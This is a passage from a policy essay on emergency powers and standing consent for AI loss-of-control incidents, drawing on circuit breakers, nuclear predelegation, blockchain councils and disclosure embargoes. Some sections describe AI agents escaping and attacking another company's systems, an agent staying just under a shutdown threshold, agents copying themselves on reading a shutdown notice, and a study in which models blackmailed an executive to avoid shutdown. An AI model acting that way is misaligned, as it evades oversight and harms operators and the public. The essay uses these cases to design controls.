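| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

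The institute says all seven indicators have appeared in experiments, academic research and systems in real use. The world is therefore already at level 2 or above, and a clause giving developers emergency powers at level 2 would make those powers permanent. The wording of level 4 leaves unclear whether one of the four items on its list is enough or all must be present. It is also unclear how to count the July attack, which began in a test and ended in another company's real systems.

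The scale describes the general state of the technology better than a single incident. A rise from level 2 to level 3 would be a good reason to staff the contact list at weekends or hold another drill. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades the severity of individual incidents as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control. An agreement could permit more drastic action at the higher grades, provided engineers can tell the grades apart in the first hour.

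China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of an emergency into four phases. The authorities first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of one and issue warnings, then respond and rescue people, and finally rebuild. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that a national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and they recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

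An agreement needs several triggers to move the parties between these phases. A warning should move them from preparation to close monitoring, a certified incident should permit action, and a further test should end the action and begin recovery. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require developers to adopt if-then policies for the first two phases. They admit that existing Chinese rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security, so the framework is more developed than the rules it contains. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks defined as unacceptable.

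### When waiting costs more than a mistake

However well the parties write the trigger, some alarms will be false. Consulting others first will catch some of these, but a real emergency gets worse in the meantime. A simple model shows how the two costs compare. Let:

- p be the chance that the alarm is true
- L be the loss per hour while a true alarm goes unanswered
- C be the cost of acting on a false alarm
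- q be the share of false alarms that consultation would catch
- t be the number of hours that consultation takes

Suppose that the actor will go ahead unless consultation exposes the alarm as false, and that partners never block a response to a true one. Acting at once then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Consulting first costs pLt in true emergencies, plus (1 − p)(1 − q)C for the false alarms that slip through. Acting at once is cheaper when

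t > q(1 − p)C / (pL).

As an invented example, let p be 0.2, q be 0.5, L be $50 million and C be $100 million. The limit is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 / (0.2 × 50), or 4 hours. If a mistake would cost $10 billion, the limit rises to 400 hours. The table varies p and C and keeps q and L the same.

| Chance that the alarm is true | Limit if a mistake costs $100 million | Limit if a mistake costs $10 billion |
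|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 hours | 1,900 hours |
| 20% | 4 hours | 400 hours |
| 50% | 1 hour | 100 hours |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 25 hours |

The limit is a maximum, not a recommended waiting time. If the limit is 400 hours and the partners can answer in two, the actor should consult them for two hours and then decide.

An alarm can be less likely to be true than it seems. Suppose one agent run in a thousand is a real escape, and a monitor flags 99% of escapes but also 1% of harmless runs. Only about 9% of its alarms will be true, because harmless runs are so much more common. With the less serious mistake, the limit is then about 10 hours. If a second monitor with the same error rates but independent errors also flags the run, the chance of a real escape rises to about 91% and the limit falls to 6 minutes. This is a good reason for the case A trigger to require two records, as long as they don't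 both come from the same faulty log.

The size of the action matters just as much. If freezing one suspect account by mistake would cost $1 million, the limit at p = 0.2 is under three minutes. Closing the whole service might cost $100 million, which returns the limit to four hours. The developer in case A could freeze the account at once and, during the freeze, consult the hosts and foreign governments about closing the whole service.

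The model leaves out a good deal, including the fact that partners sometimes block a correct response. If they would wrongly block 10% of correct responses, at a cost of $1 billion each time, the four-hour limit drops to two hours. The model also ignores the option of doing nothing, which is the better response to some alarms however quickly the partners answer. With the first set of numbers, acting at once is better than never acting only if the harm would otherwise last more than 8 hours, or 800 hours if a mistake costs $10 billion.

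Losses don't arrive at a steady hourly rate, either. If an agent is about to copy the model's weights abroad, the next ten minutes may matter more than the following week. The formula also adds up everyone's losses as though one party bore them all. In case B, a developer that won't have to compensate the hospitals calculates a much smaller C than the hospitals do. Nobody will know these quantities accurately during an attack, so the parties should estimate them beforehand for each kind of action and write the resulting time limits into the agreement.

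### Automatic halts on the stock market

Some emergencies leave no time even for a short consultation, so the trigger has to work automatically. Stock exchanges have used such triggers for decades. In the United States, a *circuit breaker* pauses trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither pause applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A 20% fall stops trading until the next day, and nobody has to certify any of these halts.

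As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the 7% breaker halted the market on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The index never fell far enough to trigger the 13% breaker. On the first three days it closed lower than it had been when the halt began, by almost 5 percentage points on the 16th. On the 18th it recovered some of its losses. The halts evidently didn't stop prices from falling, but they gave traders time to check information and find cash, and the market reopened on schedule each time.

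China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. It took effect on 4 January 2016, with a 15-minute pause if the CSI 300 index fell 5% and a halt for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Chinese shares had other troubles that week, including a falling currency, but the regulator accepted that the breaker had made the selling worse. Because only two percentage points separated the pause from the closure, investors who feared being locked in had a strong reason to sell before the second threshold.

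People who know a trigger will behave differently as it approaches. If customers learn that an AI service shuts down after a certain number of alarms, they may rush to finish their jobs as the count nears it, adding load when the operators least want it. An attacker could set off false alarms to take a defensive system offline. A capable agent that knew about the ten-machine threshold in case A could stop at nine machines. The parties could keep exact thresholds confidential, but then the people who consent would know less about what they are accepting.

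Automatic triggers also go out of date. American exchanges once set their circuit breakers in points on the Dow Jones index. By October 1997 share prices had risen so much that a fall of about 7% was enough to close the market early, and the exchanges switched to percentages the next year. A limit on the number of agents, written in 2026, could be just as outdated by 2028.

An AI circuit-breaker would lack some advantages of a market one. A share index is public and updates all day, and an exchange controls its own trading floor. There is no comparable index for loss of control, and the developer may be the only party that can see the relevant logs. The case for automatic halts is strongest when the trigger is a narrow measurement under one operator's control, such as whether agents are contacting forbidden addresses. Gruetzemacher generally rejects automatic halts for widespread shutdowns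 of power and other critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would do too much damage. This fits the formula, which favours consultation when C is very large. He also wants a broken circuit-breaker to leave the system disconnected. That default seems right for a platform that runs agents, but it could be dangerous for a system that monitors patients.

### Where the time went in 2026

Faster consent helps only when waiting for consent causes the delay, and in the July attack it didn't. By OpenAI's later account, the agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. Even an agreement that saved four hours of consultation would have shortened those nine days by about 2%.

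It took most of those nine days to find out whose agents they were. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI has since made closer monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing power. In this case, better monitoring would have been more useful than standing consent.

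An AI incident in June 2026 involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but Australia learned of it only in September, at least nine weeks later. The dates alone don't show who was at fault. If the developer discovered the access in late August, its monitoring was mainly to blame, and if it knew in June, it should have told Australia much sooner. Either way, Australia could not check the portal's records or warn patients until it knew about the incident. By contrast, when the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models, also in June, both sides already knew about the jailbreak and disagreed about what to do.

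Existing reporting rules set deadlines that look short compared with these delays. Zhang and colleagues describe most of the deadlines below, and SB 53 also sets a general 15-day limit.

| Rule | Kind of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
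| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

The deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a 24-hour rule would have required nothing of OpenAI until about 20 July, when it linked the attack to its own agents. The July break-in might not have counted under SB 53, since nobody reported an injury. Gomez and colleagues find that only one category in that law applies without confirmed harm, and it covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. They also point out that developers see most early signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them. To reduce that reluctance, the voluntary EU code provides that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

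The reports also go to authorities in the place that made the rule. A developer could meet California's deadline and leave Australia uninformed, because SB 53 doesn't oblige it to notify a foreign government whose systems its agents have entered. A standing agreement could add that duty and start the reporting deadline at reasonable suspicion instead of confirmation. It could also let the victim send evidence that developers must check against their logs. If Hugging Face had been able to send technical traces of the attack to every large developer on 13 July, and each had promised to search its own logs within six hours, OpenAI might have recognised its agents a week earlier.

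## Who may act, and who reviews the act

Even if OpenAI had recognised its agents on 13 July, someone would still have needed the authority to stop them. Spreading that authority widely doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes a February 2026 accident in which a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his shirt caught in the steps. Anyone there could have pressed the marked stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. A standing agreement should therefore name who may act and give that person a duty to respond as well as permission.

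The designated actor will usually hold *delegated authority*, which means that a person or body entitled to make a decision has let someone else make it, within limits, and can take the power back. A developer's board delegates authority when it lets the engineer on night duty shut down the service. Standing consent comes from the other party to the agreement, such as a foreign host that agrees in advance to disconnect any servers the engineer identifies. The developer in case A needs both delegated authority and standing consent.

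### Four powers that one body often holds

An urgent action requires someone to certify that the trigger is present, someone to order the action, someone to carry it out, and someone to notify the other parties. These four powers are separate, though they are easy to treat as one. In June 2026 the US government both judged Fable 5 dangerous and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, which left the company to carry out the order and tell its customers.

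The table compares five candidates for these powers. An international secretariat would be a small permanent office that serves the parties to an agreement.

| Candidate | What it knows | What it can do | What it might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty officer | The model and its logs, but little about foreign machines | Close the service, or start and stop the repair system | Less blame if the officer plays down an escape; new customers after a successful repair |
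| National AI institute | How the model behaved in tests, but not what it is doing tonight | Check evidence and test a repair, usually without power to give orders | Influence and funding if alarms are frequent |
| Minister | Intelligence reports and officials' advice | Give legal orders in one country | A reputation for decisiveness, or leverage over a company |
| Cloud host | Who rents each server and where its traffic goes | Disconnect servers within minutes | Less liability; perhaps harm to a rival, since some hosts also sell AI |
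| International secretariat | What the parties report to it | Reach every party at once | A larger role, or favour with powerful members |

In case A, the duty officer should certify the trigger, provided that the host's records match, because the officer is the only candidate who can see the agents' logs. The officer can then shut down the developer's own service and ask the hosts to disconnect the foreign servers, which they do under their standing consent. The secretariat should notify governments, because an engineer in the middle of a shutdown has no time to phone thirty ministries. A minister is needed only to compel a host that refuses.

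The developer in case B stands to gain from a release, so it shouldn't certify the need for one. A national cybersecurity agency could confirm the attacks, while the AI institute confirms that the repair passed its tests. The minister could then order the release at home. That order isn't binding abroad, where each hospital and its government would have to consent to the repair. The developer would run the system, but hospital staff could stop it on their own machines. The secretariat would notify the other governments.

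If four people must act in turn and each needs fifteen minutes, the attackers in case B get an extra hour. In case A, only the duty officer and the host have to act before the servers go offline, which suits an emergency where the agents may be copying themselves.

### Commanders who could act without the president

In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without asking him first. This is known as *predelegation*. It gave the same commander three of the four powers, since he would judge whether an attack had happened, order the response and have his forces carry it out.

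The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) traces this predelegation through declassified papers. In late 1956 Eisenhower let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and instructions for the commanders of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air commands in late 1959. These commanders could act only when there was no time for the president or a successor to decide.

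The Archive later obtained a fuller text of the instructions (Burr, ed., 2001). It listed the attacks that could justify a nuclear response, including missiles from a submarine, a major assault on large American forces abroad, and a nuclear attack on the United States. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, from The President and the Bomb, summarises a February 1957 draft of the guidelines, which limited commanders to the weapons and military targets that were necessary and required an immediate report afterwards. The instructions for the Atlantic (*Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, Office of the Historian) also required the commander to respect agreements with host countries and to warn bomber crews that he might recall them.

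Eisenhower worried about misuse, so he repeatedly tightened the wording to keep anyone from assuming the authority "through accident or misinformation". He said that giving it to a local commander would be going too far. He also wanted a senior defence official to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way. However, Burr notes that the attack on forces abroad didn't have to be nuclear. If Soviet-led armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have started the nuclear war.

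Losing contact with Washington was also fairly common. Communications with the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii failed for some part of every day. Its commander, Admiral Harry Felt, passed the authority down to officers whose ships and bases regularly lost contact with Hawaii. An AI agreement that gave a duty officer extra powers whenever nobody answered at the ministry would have the same fault, because those powers would take effect most weekends. A failure to reach someone should trigger them only if there is separate evidence of an emergency.

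John F. Kennedy left the instructions in place, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Two years later Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide. Yet in March 1964 he recommended updated instructions to Lyndon Johnson, who approved them in "basically the same" form.

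Research by Bruce Blair, cited by the National Security Archive, indicates that predelegation lasted until at least the late 1980s. Its present status isn't public. No commander is known to have used the authority, but this is weak evidence about the safeguards because the attack they were written for never came. The history does show that a policy can have no end date, and outlast the president who created it, even when each permission it grants ends with the crisis.

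### Emergency powers on blockchains

Blockchain organisations have used emergency powers more often, and mostly in public. A *blockchain* is a record of transactions that many computers keep in sync. Programs that run on it can hold and move money according to fixed rules. Changing those rules often requires a vote among the owners of a particular digital token, a group called a *DAO* (decentralised autonomous organisation). A vote can take weeks, which is too slow to stop a thief who may empty an account in minutes.

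Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, a larger blockchain. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* provides for a Security Council of twelve members, half of whom are elected by token holders each year. If nine members agree, the council can immediately make a software change that would normally take at least 42 days. It may use this power only in a security emergency, and must later publish a full report on what it did and why.

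In April 2026 thieves took about $292 million from a finance project called Kelp DAO and moved some of it to Arbitrum. The council froze 30,766 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $71 million. According to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), it did so by briefly altering a program so that it could send a transaction as if the thief had sent it. The council moved the money to an address that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can unlock, then restored the original program. (The council dates the freeze to the night of 21 April, Washington time, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) had reported it by 12:26 that morning, so it must have happened on the 20th.)

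Most people who replied to the council's report welcomed the rescue. One pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address of this kind, and that nothing limited the method to recovering stolen money. Another objected that the council hadn't published criteria for using its power or disclosed whether outside authorities were involved.

MakerDAO let anyone with enough tokens trigger an emergency shutdown. It ran a currency called Dai, which borrowers backed by depositing other assets, and holders of a token called MKR voted on its rules. A shutdown would stop the whole system and let everyone claim the assets they were owed. A minority of MKR holders could trigger one by depositing a set number of tokens in a program called the Emergency Shutdown Module. MakerDAO's *How New Blockchain Apps Make It Easier To Use DeFi* gives 50,000 tokens as the initially proposed threshold.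 By June 2022 the threshold had reached 150,000, over 15% of the supply.

Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* explains that people who deposited tokens in the shutdown module lost them permanently, even if they were right to act, unless the remaining holders chose to replace them. The loss was meant to discourage frivolous shutdowns, but a person could still profit from one. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold* works through an attack in which someone borrows MKR and sells it, triggers the shutdown, then buys the tokens back at a lower price.

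With MKR at $1,500, a deposit of 150,000 tokens would cost $225 million. If the attacker borrowed 110,000 tokens and the price fell to $75, the trade would earn 110,000 × (1,500 − 75), or about $157 million. The attacker would lose about $68 million overall. Under the same assumptions, the attacker would make a profit of nearly $7 million at the 100,000-token threshold that applied until 2022.

Raising the threshold also made an honest shutdown harder. According to the same analysis, holders who learned of a serious fault would do better to sell their tokens than to destroy them for everyone's benefit. The analysis suggests that the community consider disabling the module.

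Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, studied 705 blockchain exploits and found no major system that had carried out a full shutdown by general vote during a crisis. MakerDAO shut down an older version of Dai in May 2020, but The Block's *MakerDAO shuts down the Single-Collateral DAI system* (2020) describes a planned move to a replacement. MakerDAO's May 2025 proposal, *MKR-to-SKY Upgrade Phase One, Adding Protego To the Chainlog, Spark Proxy Spell* (2025), included disabling its shutdown module, and Sky, as MakerDAO now calls itself, lists the module as deprecated.

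### Advantage and routine

The main objection to emergency authority is that its holder can declare emergencies for private advantage, or keep declaring them until they become routine. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* describes an emergency proposal at Sky that greatly expanded how much people could borrow against their MKR tokens. Supporters called it necessary for security, while critics asked whether it was meant to consolidate control. An AI developer could likewise describe an ordinary product launch as an urgent repair, and a minister could use a vague warning to punish an unfriendly company.

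Routine use is harder to notice because each renewal can seem reasonable. Elem and Talmon cite Israel's general state of emergency, which has been in force since 1948 through repeated renewals. Some laws depend on the declaration, so the government has a reason to renew it even when the original danger has changed.

Arbitrum's council used its emergency power again within five weeks of the Kelp freeze. The Arbitrum Security Council's second *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), dated 24 May, describes a flaw that could have let anyone block future votes on major changes. No funds were at risk, and an attacker's message would have had to wait seven days before taking effect. Using the emergency power was still defensible, because the council's non-emergency procedure includes more than eleven days of waiting and would have finished too late if an attack had begun that day. A faster non-emergency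 procedure would have made the emergency action unnecessary.

The good character of the first people to hold emergency powers is therefore a poor safeguard, even if such powers don't always expand. An agreement can set limits in advance on what those people may do and require them to account for their actions afterwards.

### Limits on the person acting

A narrow power leaves less room for misuse. ENS DAO, which governs a naming service for blockchain addresses, has a council that can cancel harmful proposals but can't make any, according to ENS DAO's *Security Council*. Arbitrum's council has a narrow purpose but can make almost any change to the software in pursuit of it, so little else restrains the council if it misjudges that purpose. For case A, a power to "disconnect these servers" is safer than a power to "take all necessary measures".

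Narrow action need not be slow. In 52 incidents whose details Elem and Talmon verified, actions aimed at one account or feature took a median of 90 minutes to contain the threat, compared with 114 minutes for actions on a whole application or network. The gap is small, and the narrower actions may have been used in easier incidents. Narrow action can also leave an attacker another route. In November 2025 a blockchain company, Sonic Labs, froze suspected attackers' accounts within two hours, but 78.5% of the money escaped because the attacker could still approve transfers through another address. Freezing one customer's account in case A would fail in the same way if the agents had stolen a second customer's password.

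Requiring several signatures prevents anyone from acting alone. If nine of twelve members must sign, an attacker has to corrupt nine people, but four who are asleep or opposed can block the action. If each member independently has a 90% chance of being reachable within half an hour, at least nine will be reachable 97% of the time. That falls to 79% if each member's chance is 80%, and to 23% if it is 60%. At 60%, a group of three that needs two signatures could still reach enough members 65% of the time. This is why *Security Council Members*, Arbitrum's list of duties, asks for people in different time zones who take part in drills.

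In Arbitrum's May action, the council heard of the flaw almost 66 hours before the repair was ready to sign, then signed and executed it within 40 minutes. Requiring several signatures would therefore add little delay in case B if testing the repair takes all night anyway. It could add too much delay in case A, where a single officer should be able to freeze a suspect account. It also doesn't help much when all the signatories rely on the same mistaken briefing.

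Automatic expiry can apply to a single permission or to the power itself. Eisenhower's instructions had only the first kind. ENS has the second, because anyone can remove its council's power after two years. The expiry also limits how long thieves who stole the council's keys could block every vote. Expiry doesn't slow a response before the date arrives, but it may prevent any response afterward. In November 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in Balancer, a trading system. Its team paused the newer pools of money, but the right to pause some older ones had expired, and the theft from those succeeded.

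Elem and Talmon recommend that the right to pause expire only after the system passes agreed security checks, and that councils be reauthorised regularly. But checks can be delayed for years, and voters can renew a mandate without thinking. In addition to the 48-hour limit on each action in case A, an AI agreement could end the actor's mandate after a year unless the parties who gave consent vote to renew it.

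### Answering for the act

Keeping a written record doesn't have to cause delay if software does it automatically. In case A, the record should show the evidence, the order, the time of each disconnection and who approved it. Arbitrum's April report gave the amount, the method and links to the transactions, but readers couldn't tell whether anyone outside the council had asked for the freeze. The host should keep its own copy of the messages and logs, because people who write the record of their own actions can leave out whatever embarrasses them.

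The record is most useful to reviewers who took no part in the decision. For case A, they could be engineers from an AI institute in a country that hosted none of the servers, with a thirty-day deadline. Their review does not delay the emergency response unless the prospect of it makes the actor cautious, but it comes too late to help a hospital whose service stopped on Friday night.

Arbitrum came close to such a separation because the council froze the money and token holders decided where it should go. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that they approved its release to a relief effort with 90.96% support. But they did not vote on whether the council should have taken the money.

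The suspected thieves were North Korean, so people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea then claimed the money. Gerstein served a restraining notice on their behalf (Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*). Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Granted Liability Reprieve in North Korea Asset Forfeiture Case* reported that a federal judge later allowed a transfer to the software company Aave, which was to hold the money while the court considered the claims. Something similar could happen in case A if a host freezes a server and the police or a creditor then prevents the host from returning it. The agreement should specify who looks after frozen property, though it can't stop a court from intervening.

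Compensation protects customers from bearing the cost of somebody else's mistake. It also discourages careless alarms. The 2005 maritime protocol makes the boarding state liable for some unfounded boardings for much the same reason. But a developer that must pay for every false alarm and receives nothing for a true one will wait too long. MakerDAO's shutdown mechanism was an extreme example, because the people who triggered it had to pay even when they were right.

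The parties could set up a common fund that pays for honest mistakes, and charge the actor when it ignored the procedure or hid evidence. Reviewers would then have to decide which case applied, which might take months. A rich government might also break the rules and simply pay the charge. Money is a poor remedy if a failed repair has contributed to a patient's death.

A party that no longer trusts the actor can withdraw its standing consent as a final protection, but withdrawal can be too slow. Arbitrum's token holders can abolish the council's emergency power only through the ordinary process, which takes at least 42 days, and the council could act again in that time. Withdrawal can also be too easy for the people the power was meant to guard against. A majority could vote to switch off MakerDAO's module, even though the module was partly a defence against a malicious majority.

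Some actors give up the power themselves. After the emergency group at StakeWise, another finance project, recovered $20.7 million in November 2025, the StakeWise team started a vote to renounce the group's powers. Giving up such powers removes a source of possible abuse, but also the means of responding to the next theft. An AI agreement could let each network owner immediately suspend consent for its own machines, but require a slower vote to change the common rules. A hospital in case B that suspends its consent would still need to tell the developer how its staff intend to close the flaw, because attackers could otherwise use its server to reach the hospitals still in the agreement.

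## Secrecy

The parties to a standing agreement will sometimes have good reason to keep information secret, because a notice can also help attackers. For example, if a hospital sends a message suspending its consent, attackers who read it learn that the hospital's server still has the flaw and that nobody will repair it that night. The parties can keep four different secrets, each with its own justification and drawback.

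| Secret | Best reason for it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| That the agreement exists | A government may consent only if it doesn't have to defend its consent in public | People affected can't object, and a later government or a new duty officer may not know about it |
| What it permits | Attackers can't stay just below a threshold they don't know | Outsiders can't tell whether an actor has exceeded its permission |
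| That someone is using it now | Attackers have no warning to hide or speed up | People who depend on the system can't prepare |
| The evidence behind its use | The evidence may expose a source, or a flaw that is still open | Outsiders can't check the decision, as with the June 2026 directive against Anthropic |

An action in progress needs to stay secret only until it is over, which in case B may be Saturday morning. Evidence may have to stay secret longer, because a flaw remains dangerous until most owners have fixed it. But if a government hides an agreement because voters would object to it, the secrecy has no natural end, since voters will probably still object next year.

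### What a notice gives away

Suppose the developer in case B sends hospitals and governments a full notice two hours before the repairs begin. The notice names the faulty software, describes the attacks and explains what the AI system will do. It could give away four things:

- **A capability.** Rivals learn that an AI system can do this work, so they know it is worth trying to build one.
- **A weakness.** The flaw is still open on most machines, and attackers who didn't know about it now know where to look. If the notice includes the patch, they can compare the old code with the new.
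- **A source.** If the notice mentions a planned attack that only the attackers had discussed, they will realise that someone is reading their messages.
- **Time.** Attackers have two hours to enter more servers before the repairs arrive. A rival could use them to rush out its own system.

The developer can avoid much of this by sending each recipient only what it needs to act. A cloud host in case A needs the addresses of the rented servers and instructions to disconnect them and keep the disks. It can compare the addresses with its own records without seeing the agents' logs.

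In case A, the agents may read the notice, since they already use a customer's account. Many companies also let AI assistants read the chat channels where their engineers would plan a shutdown. An agent that learns it will lose its credentials at 11:40 could copy itself before then.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* gave models control of a fictional company's email, where they could read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut them down at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and some models from other developers did so about as often. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and those models are now out of date. The experiment still shows that a message about a shutdown can change what a model does before the shutdown happens.

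The developer in case A should therefore revoke the credentials first and send written notices a few minutes later. If the hosts have to act at the same moment, the developer can phone them on a line that no agent can reach, though the hosts will need a way to check who is calling. Keeping the agreement itself secret would be much less useful. If its text is public, a model may have read it in training, so the shutdown has to work even if the model knows the terms.

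### The Korea Minute

In 1960 Japan gave the United States a form of standing consent and kept it secret. The two countries were revising the treaty that let American forces use bases in Japan, and many Japanese feared that operations from those bases would draw them into a war. To reassure them, the governments published an exchange of notes in which the United States promised to consult Japan before launching combat operations from Japanese territory.

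The most detailed account of the secret exception comes from a panel of academics whom Japan's foreign minister appointed in 2009. Its report, *いわゆる「密約」問題に関する有識者委員会報告書* (Kitaoka, Hatano and colleagues, 2010), describes how Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi tried to close a loophole in the published notes by having a phrase about "circumstances prevailing at the time" removed, so that nobody would think an emergency could excuse the Americans from consulting.

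In July 1959 the US ambassador, Douglas MacArthur II, told Kishi that renewed fighting in Korea would have to be an exception, because American forces might need to respond from Japan at once and the United States couldn't promise to consult first. Japanese negotiators wanted no secret documents and objected that this one would undermine the published promise, but they gave way in December. According to the ministry's files, MacArthur and Foreign Minister Aiichiro Fujiyama initialled the text, which became known as the Korea Minute, on 6 January 1960.

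In the Minute, MacArthur asks for Japan's view of such an emergency. Fujiyama replies, with Kishi's permission, that US forces under the United Nations command "may" use the bases for combat operations that they must begin immediately after an attack on UN forces in Korea. This was fairly precise standing consent that specified the actor, the trigger and the class of actions. But in April 1960 Kishi told parliament that American forces acting for the UN would need prior consultation for all operations from the bases.

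Another prime minister, Eisaku Sato, later tried to replace the Minute. In May 1969 a Japanese official told the American embassy that Sato and his foreign minister considered it outdated and feared that a leak would seriously damage security relations. That November Sato said publicly that if South Korea came under attack and American forces needed the bases, Japan would decide its position "positively and promptly" in prior consultation. US officials had asked for the word "favorably", but the Japanese side thought this sounded like a promise to agree even against Japan's interests.

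The panel concludes that the Minute then lapsed in practice, although the two governments never formally ended it. In 1974 American officials considered asking Japan to extend it but decided to leave the matter unresolved.

### What disclosure did to trust

Officials kept denying Japan's secret pacts long after outsiders had learned of them. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, recalls an interview in which former prime minister Kiichi Miyazawa, asked about the secret pacts of 1960, replied that "I don't know" was the only possible answer, although he did know. Japan Press Weekly (2011) reports that in 1997 the Foreign Ministry told a Communist member of parliament that it saw no need to obtain American documents about the Korea pact. According to files released in 2011, it already had them. Japan Press Weekly belongs to the Communist Party, which had exposed the pact,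 so it wasn't neutral.

The official denials ended after a change of government in 2009. The Foreign Ministry (2010) reports that its investigators searched 4,423 files, found two apparent copies of the Minute and released 331 documents. Kitaoka's panel then confirmed that the Minute had existed. It also examined a tacit understanding that let American ships carrying nuclear weapons call at Japanese ports without prior consultation. Tanaka (2010), in *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov’t policy shift*, reports that the panel called the government's explanations of the port calls dishonest. Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada hoped the inquiry would help restore public trust in diplomacy and expected it not to affect security arrangements.

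There is little direct evidence of whether trust recovered. Kitaoka and colleagues cite two newspaper polls from June 1981, in which 77% and 80% of respondents didn't believe the government was keeping nuclear weapons out of Japan. These polls were about port calls, not the Korea Minute, but they indicate that the public can stop believing an official denial decades before anyone confirms the secret.

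The inquiry also gave people new reasons for suspicion. The panel found no signed original of the Minute and no records of some of the final negotiating sessions. The Japan Times' *Holes in diplomatic history* (2010) reports that ten days after the panel published its findings, a former official testified that he had handed his successor five red boxes containing 58 documents on the port-call agreement. Klingner (2010) complained in *Politics of Well-Known Japanese “Secrets” Risk American Nuclear Umbrella* that the inquiry conveniently let the new ruling party attack its predecessor.

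When legislators questioned Okada two days after the report, he said the Minute had been unavoidable in 1960, given the recent Korean War and the difference in power between the two countries, according to the Foreign Ministry's record. But he thought the government should have disclosed it about twenty years earlier, when the Cold War ended. This seems fair, and it points to a flaw in the arrangement, which gave nobody a duty to check every few years whether the reason for secrecy still applied.

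### How software makers keep a secret for a while

People in computer security use a more limited form of secrecy every week. In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately. The two agree on an *embargo*, a period in which nobody publishes the details, and the maker uses it to prepare a fix. The maker may also tell a few others whose help it needs, such as cloud hosts. The finder and the maker publish the details when the fix is ready or the embargo ends.

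How long a flaw can be kept secret depends on who sets the rules. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. A private mailing list for companies and volunteers who distribute versions of the Linux operating system allows at most 14 days. These deadlines put pressure on makers that might otherwise keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

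The embargo on two processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, lasted much longer but still broke before the planned date. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them in advance. The flaws let a malicious program use traces of this guesswork to read data it shouldn't see, such as passwords. Project Zero told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies eventually agreed to wait until 9 January 2018 to publish, because so many processors and operating systems needed changes.

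Programmers had to repair Linux in public, and outsiders noticed large, hurried changes with little explanation. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that his company's chips weren't open to the attacks the new protection was meant to stop, and he mentioned the kind of guesswork involved. The Register, a technology news site, published a story on 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day, six days earlier than planned.

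The embargo had lasted 216 of its planned 222 days when the repair work revealed the secret, without anyone having to leak it. The same could happen within hours in case B, where anyone with access to a repaired server could study the change.

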